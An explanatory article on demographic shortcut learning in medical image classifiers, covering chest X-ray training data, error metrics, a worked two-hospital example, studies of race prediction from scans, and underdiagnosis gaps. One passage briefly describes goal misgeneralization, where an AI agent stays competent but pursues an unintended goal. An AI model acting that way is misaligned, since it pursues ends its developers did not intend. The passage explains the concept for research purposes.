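# Demographic shortcut learning in medical imaging and other classifiers

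## How an image classifier can come to rely on a patient's group

Demographic shortcut learning is a fault in which an image classifier's prediction, usually of a disease, depends partly on the race, sex or age of the person in the picture. Researchers have studied it mostly in medical imaging, and mostly on chest X-rays, because a few hospitals have released very large collections of them. Two findings motivate this research: neural networks can predict a patient's sex, age and self-reported race (a social category, not a measure of genetic ancestry) from an X-ray, and disease classifiers trained on the same X-rays often make more errors for some groups than for others.

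Researchers disagree about how the two findings connect, and each explanation calls for a different repair. Some think the network has learned a bad feature, others think it has learned a proxy for the goal its developers had in mind, and others think the problem lies in the labels and the patient population.

### Training a disease classifier

A disease classifier takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each condition it covers, which its users read as a probability. To build one, developers need a large number of images, each with a record of which conditions are present. Much of the research uses two public collections. The first, released in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The second, MIMIC-CXR, holds 377,110 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taken from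 2011 to 2016. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the most convenient form of this collection.

Software, rather than doctors, labeled these images, using reports that radiologists had written in the ordinary course of care. The tool that Irvin and colleagues built searches each report for phrases matching 14 observations, applies rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation. Uncertain labels are common. In the CheXpert training data, for example, 2.4% of studies are labeled positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are labeled uncertain. The software also makes mistakes. When a radiologist checked 687 Boston reports for Johnson and colleagues, 97% of the reports that the tool had marked as mentioning pleural effusion (fluid around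 the lungs) did mention it. The label "No Finding" was correct for 38% of the reports that received it, in a sample chosen to contain plenty of disease.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network has two parts. A feature extractor, or backbone, uses many layers of arithmetic to turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The features come from training rather than human design. In DenseNet-121, a common choice for X-rays, training sets about seven million parameters.

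Training usually starts from a network that already sorts everyday photographs. The software runs a batch of X-rays through it, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average error. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. If the network outputs a probability *p* of illness, the penalty is −log *p* for an ill patient and −log(1 − *p*) for a healthy one, so a confident wrong answer receives a large penalty. Because the penalty is averaged over images, small groups carry little weight. Black patients account for 7% of the scans in the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used, and so for roughly 7% of the terms in the average.

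The average penalty is lowest when the output for each image equals the true share of similar-looking images that come from ill patients. The classifier can therefore lower its average penalty by using anything in the picture that shifts this share. A shadow on the lung shifts it, a clue to the patient's age may too, and the penalty has no term that distinguishes between them.

The classifier outputs a probability, and its developers or users choose the threshold above which it reports disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as one might for screening. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a measure that balances missed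 cases against false alarms.

### Measuring its errors

Once a classifier has a threshold, it can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it calls ill. The false-negative rate is the share of ill patients whom it calls healthy, an error known as underdiagnosis. An error-rate gap is the difference in either rate between two groups.

The label "No Finding" often causes confusion because a positive means that nothing is wrong, so underdiagnosed patients are false positives on this label rather than false negatives, as they are on disease labels. Yang and colleagues therefore compare groups by false-positive rate on "No Finding" and by false-negative rate on every disease.

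AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, a classifier can have a high AUROC and still output probabilities that are far too high or too low. Calibration measures whether those probabilities match how often disease occurs. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 30% of cases with a stated risk of 30% have the disease.

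Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, varies widely between collections. In the data that Yang and colleagues assembled, pleural effusion appears in 38.6% of images from CheXpert, 20.0% of those from MIMIC-CXR and 5.9% of those from PadChest, a Spanish collection. This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical classification tasks and found that shifts in prevalence alone worsened calibration, led to poor decision rules and made test scores from the development data misleading.

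### An example with two hospitals

Suppose a classifier is trained on X-rays from a hospital that serves two groups of equal size, A and B. The disease affects 40% of patients in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it show a certain sign on X-ray. The sign is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. To find the chance that a patient with the sign is ill, we convert the prevalence in their group to odds, multiply by 4, and convert the result back to a probability.

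| Patients | Prevalence | Odds before | Odds after (× 4) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.73 |
| Group B | 10% | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.31 |
| Both together | 25% | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 / 2.33 = 0.57 |

A classifier that infers the patient's group from the image gives a score of 0.73 to a group A patient with the sign and 0.31 to a group B patient with the same sign. A classifier that ignores the group gives both patients 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5, the first classifier flags only the patient from group A. If the patient from group B is ill, the hospital misses a case that the second classifier would have caught.

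Still, 0.31 is the correct figure at the training hospital. Of 1,000 patients in group B, 80 ill ones and 180 healthy ones show the sign, and 80 out of 260 is 31%. The group-using classifier is calibrated in both groups, while the group-blind classifier's 57% is too low for A and too high for B.

Both classifiers are then moved to a new hospital where the prevalence is 25% in each group. The correct probability for a patient with the sign is now 0.57 in either group. The group-using classifier still outputs 0.73 and 0.31 because its parameters have not changed. The results below are for 1,000 patients from each group at each hospital.

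| | Training hospital: uses group | Training hospital: ignores group | New hospital: uses group | New hospital: ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong decisions (of 2,000) | 300 | 400 | 450 | 400 |
| Ill patients missed in A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Ill patients missed in B | 100 | 20 | 250 | 50 |

Training minimises the quantity in the top row, which is lower for the group-using classifier at the training hospital. That classifier also has a higher AUROC there and makes fewer wrong decisions, so developers who tested only on that hospital's patients would choose it.

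The group-using classifier misses 20% of the ill patients in group A and all of those in group B at both hospitals, so the gap in error rates existed before the move. The move does change the tradeoff in clearing group B patients who show the sign. At the original hospital, clearing them spares 180 healthy people a false alarm and misses 80 ill ones, while at the new hospital it spares 150 and misses 200. Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.80 at the new hospital, so AUROC would not help anyone choose between them there.

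The harm depends on the threshold. At 0.3 the two classifiers make identical decisions, and a hospital that feared missed disease more than false alarms might well choose that threshold. The example also exaggerates the difference between the groups, since group A's odds of disease are six times group B's. Glocker and colleagues report pleural effusion in 41% of scans from White patients and 33% of those from Black patients in CheXpert, which makes the odds about 1.4 times as high for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR the figures are 27% and 16%, and the odds are about 1.9 times as high. With differences of that size, a race cue would still help a classifier, but much less than in the example.

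### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They separate shortcuts from other rules by when each fails. Most possible rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts succeed on those examples too, but only the intended rule also succeeds when the data change in ways that should not matter. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations.

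A demographic shortcut is a shortcut that relies on group membership. For a network to learn one, it must be able to identify a patient's group from the image. The disease rate must also vary with the group, as *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out for age and sex. If both groups in the example had a prevalence of 25% at the training hospital, knowing a patient's group would not help the network predict disease.

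Zech and colleagues documented a real case of the two-hospital problem, with the hospital in place of the demographic group. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions also indicated the hospital. A pneumonia classifier trained on both sites had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

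That drop could have other causes, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the hospitals. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at each hospital, AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals' patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUROC was 0.899 on the training hospitals' patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise on the training hospitals' patients is hard to explain unless the model used the hospital cue.

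The reason networks use such cues so readily is less settled. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to ease of learning. They argue that common training methods favour simple functions, and that cross-entropy loss does little to make a network learn other predictors once a simple one works. They add that larger datasets rarely remove the problem, because even very large and varied ones contain systematic biases.

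Some uses of group information are legitimate. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a classifier unable to use such facts may perform worse. A classifier that relies on them too heavily makes its errors on atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. Brown and colleagues therefore use "shortcut" only for an influence of the group that affects fairness without considerably improving performance. By that definition, the group-using classifier in the example is hardly taking a shortcut at the training hospital, where using the group raises its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86, but it clearly is at the new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut more broadly, as a rule that works on the training data through a correlation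 that need not hold elsewhere. By that definition, which is more useful here, the classifier takes a shortcut at both hospitals.

### Encoding and reliance

A network may encode a patient's group without relying on it. It encodes the group if the group can be predicted from its internal features, and it relies on the group if its disease predictions depend on that information. The standard test for encoding is a probe, in which researchers freeze the feature extractor, attach a new final layer, and train only that layer to predict race, sex or age. If that layer succeeds, the features encode the group.

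A probe can predict a patient's group from a classifier's features even when the classifier does not use the group to predict disease, because the probe has its own weights. Suppose an extractor ends in two features, *x* and *y*. Disease raises both equally, while membership of group A raises *x* and lowers *y* by the same amount. The final layer for disease adds the two features, which cancels the effect of group. A probe for the group subtracts *y* from *x*, which cancels the effect of disease. Both predictions succeed, but the disease prediction does not depend on the group. Probing alone cannot distinguish this model from one in which disease and group are so entangled that solving one task partly solves the other. Glocker and colleagues draw this distinction and regard only the entangled kind of model as one to avoid.

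The distinction between encoding a patient's group and relying on it has held up on newer and larger networks. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that encoding, dependence and gaps between groups are three separable quantities. A classifier that relies on the group must still encode it in some form.

### Lost skill or wrong goal

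AI alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their makers intend, distinguish two ways a trained system can fail after a distribution shift. In capability misgeneralization, the system can no longer do the task competently. In goal misgeneralization, the subject of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), it stays competent but behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place.

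It matters which of these a biased X-ray classifier shows, because the two need different fixes. If the classifier cannot recognise disease in group B at all, it needs better data or better features. If it can, but the group cue overrides what it recognises, the ability is already there and a much smaller change might bring it out. At the new hospital, the group-using classifier still handles the sign correctly, multiplying the odds by 4. Only its starting odds are wrong, because they are those of the hospital where it was trained. This could be called a failure at the task, or a competent estimate of how likely the patient would be to have the disease at the training hospital. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment* warns that the two kinds of failure are often very difficult to tell apart, because it can be unclear what a model is capable of in the first place.

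## What models can read about a patient from an X-ray or scan

Medical images reveal a patient's sex and age because anatomy varies with both. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which networks predicted sex from chest X-rays, and both sex and age from photographs of the retina. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) predicted sex from chest CT scans with an AUROC of 0.998, using the features of a foundation model, a large network that developers train on unlabeled images and then adapt to many tasks. Their age predictions had a typical error of 3.8 years. Everyone in the data was between 55 and 74, so guessing the average age for every patient would have given an error of only about 5.1 years by the same measure.

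Even when a network predicts sex, it may rely on a cue that is specific to its dataset. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to redraw retinal photographs with one visual trait made stronger or weaker, and recorded how a sex classifier's output changed. The output moved towards "male" when the blood vessels behind the retina became more visible. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the specialists who reviewed the redrawn images suspected that the link came from the dataset, perhaps because its men and women had different rates of short-sightedness.

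Models' ability to identify race is harder to explain, because radiologists know of no sign of race on an X-ray. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on removing identifying details from medical images, says radiologists do no better than chance at identifying race from X-rays.

### Race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues trained standard networks to predict the self-reported race of Asian, Black and White patients. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the hospitals recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients. The main experiments used three chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta, with 90,518 patients. Black patients make up 5% of CheXpert, 17% of MIMIC-CXR and 47% of the Emory data.

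Gichoya and colleagues tested each network on new patients from the collection used to train it, and AUROC for telling each racial group from the others was between 0.97 and 0.99. When they tested it on the other two collections, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, and was lowest for Asian patients at Emory, who make up less than 4% of that collection.

For other kinds of image, the networks only had to tell Black patients from White ones. A network trained on chest CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial had an AUROC of 0.96 on other patients in the trial, 0.87 at Emory and 0.90 at Stanford. The AUROC was 0.81 for mammograms, 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.87 for hand X-rays, all on patients from the same source as the training images. The study's abstract lists 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammograms as external validation results, but the 0.99, 0.96 and 0.81 come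 from patients in the same sources as the training images. The networks still transferred very well between hospitals for chest X-rays and fairly well for CT. The study did not test transfer for mammograms.

### The explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

A network might predict race from a trait that varies with race, such as body size. If so, a simple model given only the patient's body-mass index (BMI) should predict race nearly as well. Gichoya and colleagues ran this test for several factors that hospitals record.

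| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Whether the hospital had recorded a body-mass index | 0.52 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels, CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size combined | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The mammogram | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

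They also tested how well race could be predicted from the images when one factor was held roughly constant. Among patients of similar body-mass index, AUROC for race stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients with the label "No Finding", it was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients, close to the figures for all patients. Age made no appreciable difference either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, explains why age was checked: if the network were detecting the accumulated effects of worse living conditions and care, it should recognise race more easily in older patients.

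When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal distribution of disease across races, AUROC for Black patients was 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. They list this figure in a table but do not discuss it in the text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, so a smaller training set may account for the drop. Differences in disease may also contribute more to the signal than the other tests suggest.

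Bone density was another candidate, because some studies have found it to be higher on average in Black patients than in White ones. Dense bone shows up bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues clipped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks on the resulting images. AUROC for Black patients was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert, hardly lower than before. But they could not check how much bone remained visible after the clipping.

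The remaining experiments degraded the images to find out which features reveal a patient's race. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry its overall shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. Networks trained on low-pass images recognised race well until the blurring became severe, and those trained on high-pass images did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. A network can therefore recognise race from either kind of pattern alone.

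Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels had little effect, with AUROC staying above 0.95. Banerjee and colleagues report that AUROC for Black and White patients fell to about 0.92 at 80 by 80 pixels and to 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4.

To test for cues in one place, such as a technician's corner marker, the team divided each image into nine squares. Blacking out any single square left AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. They also trained networks on one square alone, and Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases this was almost as good as using the whole image. The figures from Banerjee and colleagues vary more, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 in the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 in the bottom row. In another test, they took a network trained on whole images and showed it either the lungs alone or the image with the lungs removed. AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 for the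 lungs and 0.85 to 0.87 for the rest. The signal is spread widely, but much of it lies outside the lungs and towards the top of the image, around the shoulders and neck.

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single machine model or a single hospital location, and report that the networks still performed well. Performance fell but stayed above chance on photographs of X-rays from CheXpert.

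These tests rule out some simple explanations for how the networks predict race. A corner marker cannot fully explain it, because the networks do not need any single region of the image. A quirk of one hospital cannot either, because the networks also work at other hospitals. The hospital's records of body-mass index and diagnoses predict race far too weakly to explain an AUROC of 0.98.

The tests are less able to rule out explanations that the records describe only roughly. An X-ray shows how enlarged the heart is, which a label for heart failure does not. A network could combine many such details, each slightly more common in one group, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Removing one square at a time cannot rule this out, because the other eight may contain different cues that the network could use instead. Testing at a second hospital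 does not rule out the influence of habits of care that both hospitals share.

### Imaging practice as a source of the signal

Because the networks also worked on images from other hospitals, Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they do not depend on local differences in how staff image patients of different races. They add that all patients within each dataset, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, were imaged in the same locations by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is questionable because a single hospital takes chest X-rays in two views, and the view used could vary with race. Staff normally take the X-ray from back to front with the patient standing. If a patient is too ill to stand, they bring a portable machine to the bed and take it from front to back.

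William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications, 2024) examined how technical recording parameters, such as the view, affect a network's ability to detect race. It found that they contribute substantially, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). The full title of Lotter's paper also states that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, which suggests that they matter for disease classifiers as well as race classifiers.

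Lotter's finding contradicts the claim that imaging practice plays no part, but it is compatible with most of the measurements behind that claim. Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so a pattern that a network learned in Boston could still improve its predictions in Atlanta. The view alone cannot explain an AUROC of 0.98, though. A cue with two values gives an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference in its frequency between two groups, so one view would have to be 96 percentage points more common in one racial group than in the others. Exposure and other settings take many values and could add more, and the view is probably one of several contributors.

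Lang and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, applied their redrawing method to a classifier that predicts whether a patient is Black, and found three traits that shifted its output. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability, while larger upper lungs and a higher collarbone lowered it. Their panel considered the last two likely confounders, traits that happen to vary with race in the data for some other reason. A high collarbone is typical of bedside X-rays, which use a different view. The panel had expected bedside images to be more common among Black patients, who have higher rates of hospital admission, but White patients had relatively more of them in this collection. If bedside images can be more common among Black patients at one hospital and White patients at another, a network that relied mainly on the view should sometimes fail badly at a new hospital. The networks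 that Gichoya and colleagues tested lost only a few hundredths of AUROC at new hospitals, which suggests that they did not rely mainly on the view.

The bone result seems to conflict with the clipping experiment, in which networks did not need the brightest pixels. But a network may use bone when it is visible and other cues when it is not, so both results can be true. Lang and colleagues also caution against a biological explanation, because nutrition and environment affect bone density and their method finds correlations rather than causes.

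Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays and discarded the pixels' positions, which removed all the anatomy. A model given only these counts distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of up to 0.77. The counts survive many kinds of damage to an image, which helps to explain why some signal remains afterwards. The result does not show where the signal comes from, because the greys depend on exposure and image processing as well as the patient's tissues.

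More recently, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe differences between chest X-rays that a race classifier labelled White or Asian. In *RadDiff*, they trained the classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays and selected images that it labelled with more than 95% confidence. Their system wrote candidate descriptions of how the two sets differ and ranked them by how well they separated the images. Descriptions of the White set mentioned implanted ports, breathing tubes and hernias. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race recognition.

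That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. *RadDiff* is better evidence that ports and tubes can accompany a race prediction than that they account for it. The classifier was only about 75% accurate, so it may have missed whatever the stronger networks use. The system also builds its descriptions from captions in the style of radiology reports, which favours things radiologists write about, such as tubes and disease, so subtle textures would not appear in its list. Gichoya and colleagues had also included a label for medical devices among their 14 diagnostic labels, and all the labels together gave at most 0.61.

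### Evidence from other kinds of scan

In heart ultrasound, confounding may explain most of a model's ability to predict race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, and their age estimates were off by 9.3 years on average. For race, the AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.71. A model given only a list of each patient's other illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62.

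Duffy and colleagues then deliberately confounded race with sex by building training sets of equal size in which the two overlapped to different degrees. In a set with 80% bias, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. Across these experiments and similar ones with age, AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. With complete overlap, it approached the AUROC for sex or age, because the network could predict race by recognising men or older people. Changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex or age.

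The experiment shows that a confounder can produce apparent race recognition, and how much. It does not establish that the same thing happens on chest X-rays. Recorded age, sex, disease and body size predicted race with a score of about 0.65 in the X-ray data, similar to the illness list in the ultrasound study, while the X-ray images scored more than 0.95. Whatever accounts for that difference seems to be largely missing from ultrasound.

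A study of heart MRI scans suggests that models can tell a patient's race mainly from tissue outside the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and matched the two groups by age and sex. All the scans came from one site, with the same scanner model and settings. A network still told the groups apart with 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 55% when Lee and colleagues cropped the images tightly around the heart, but only to 91% when they blurred the heart and left everything else unchanged.

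The researchers also produced heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network. The most influential region was in the heart for 6% of test images, in other anatomy, such as the fat under the skin, for 42%, and in image artefacts for 50%. Some of these artefacts are faint echoes of skin and fat that the scanning process creates. Differences in equipment or settings can hardly explain this result, but differences in build might, since the Black volunteers had a somewhat higher average body-mass index (28.6 against 26.9). The study is also small, with 84 people in the test set, and fat may matter less on an X-ray than on an MRI scan.

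Models can also predict race from some of the microscope slides of tissue that pathologists use to diagnose cancer and other diseases. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes earlier work on skin samples in which models could still predict race after researchers controlled for the mix of diseases. Part of the signal came from the outer layer of the skin, plausibly because of its pigment. Pigment would be much easier to explain than any cue yet found on X-rays, which suggests that race recognition has different causes in different kinds of image.

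### Race information in disease classifiers

Most of the networks described so far were trained to predict race, and the features of a disease classifier may hold much less information about it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, then tested how well its features predicted race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, well below the figures for dedicated race classifiers but far above chance.

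Sutariya and Petersen obtained much lower values in 2026. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on 34,400 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, and probed it for four racial and ethnic groups. They compared three ways of preparing the images: blacking out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them (masking), trimming the image to a rectangle around the lungs (cropping), and evening out the contrast in small tiles. The table gives AUROC on MIMIC-CXR patients in Boston and on 51,627 CheXpert patients at Stanford, whose images were not used in training.

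| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Masking lowered race recognition the most at Stanford, but it also reduced disease accuracy the most. Cropping barely reduced disease accuracy, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but the evidence that it does so is thin. Cropping did not lower race recognition in Boston, so the drop of 0.03 at Stanford may mean only that the probe's cue transfers less well. The average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

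Sutariya and Petersen point out that even the baseline that produced the starting value of 0.64 followed practices that earlier work had linked to lower bias, including using only frontal views and randomly changing the training images. The value is also close to the AUROC of 0.66 that Jabbour and colleagues reported for race on 1,296 chest X-rays, a result that Gichoya and colleagues had treated as an anomaly. Jabbour and colleagues had trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on the new images. That procedure is close to a probe, so the low figure may reflect the limits of the features the network had already learned rather than a lack of information about race in the X-rays.

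Gichoya and colleagues write that models able to recognize a patient's race from an image "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They infer this from their own results and earlier reports of unequal error rates, and they acknowledge that their study established no new disparities. A model's ability to recognize race shows that the image contains this information, but it doesn't show that a disease classifier relies on it.

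Lee and colleagues found that a network's features can contain information about race even when that information was not useful in training. They trained networks to outline the chambers of the heart, using scans of Black volunteers only, White volunteers only, or various mixtures of the two. They then tried to predict race from each network's features on test scans of both groups. Accuracy was about 95% every time, even for the networks trained on a single race, which had seen no racial differences during training and so could not have learned to use them for the task.

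## Where error rates differ between groups

Much of the research on unequal errors builds on *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study of which ill patients a classifier is most likely to call healthy. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks, with only the images as input, on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection, and all three combined (707,626 images). They then set one threshold for all patients and compared groups by underdiagnosis rate, measured as the false-positive rate for the label "No Finding".

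On MIMIC-CXR, the networks underdiagnosed women, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients under 20 more often than others. The same was true of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were usually underdiagnosed even more often. Hispanic women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. For the other collections, the researchers could compare only age and sex.

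| Training and test data | Sex with most underdiagnosis | Age with most underdiagnosis | Age with most, among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| NIH | Men | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| All three | Women | 0–20 | 0–20 |

The NIH results differ, perhaps because the test set had only 37 images for estimating the rate for patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying, and "No Finding" there rules out a different list of diseases.

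The race results have limits too. The Boston hospital's data include race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so those comparisons exclude about 100,000 X-rays. The confidence intervals come from training each network five times and testing it on the same patients each time, so they reflect variation between training runs but not between samples of patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with the highest rates of being wrongly called healthy had the lowest rates of being wrongly called ill. A classifier that was only noisier for some groups would make more of both errors for them, so they concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing those groups. However, the share of patients called healthy who were in fact ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger people than for older ones, because few of the youngest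 patients were ill to begin with. Other researchers dispute what the underdiagnosis figures measure, since the groups differ in disease prevalence and possibly in label quality.

### Too few examples or a shortcut

A demographic shortcut is only one reason a classifier might make more errors on a group. Another is that the training data contain few members of the group, so the network may never learn what disease looks like in them.

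In the two-hospital example, suppose a classifier recognised the sign poorly in group B and flagged 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones there, instead of 80% and 20%. Both error rates would double, and AUROC within group B would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. The group-using classifier, by contrast, misses every ill patient in group B at a threshold of 0.5 but raises no false alarms there. Its AUROC within the group is still 0.80 because it ranks patients with the sign above those without it.

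A low AUROC within a group suggests that the network recognises disease poorly in that group. More false positives and fewer false negatives than in other groups suggest that the group's scores run too high, and the reverse suggests that they run too low. Neither pattern proves the cause. Disease may be harder to see in some groups however many examples the network was trained on, and a group's scores may run low because its patients have milder disease. Researchers know in advance which cue is misleading in test sets of birds or hair colour, but they usually do not know this for patients.

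### Race, sex and age on chest X-rays

Race gaps on chest X-rays mostly follow the second pattern. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 classifiers, one for each pairing of nine public feature extractors with 13 findings. It set each classifier's threshold to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set. Each gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest values among racial groups.

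| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Typical AUROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |

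Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical classifier raised a false alarm on 13% of images from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. It caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% of those in White patients. In CheXpert, Black patients most often had both the fewest false alarms and the lowest detection rate. These results are in the same direction as the underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. However, the racial differences in detection rate were not significant in either hospital when tested alone.

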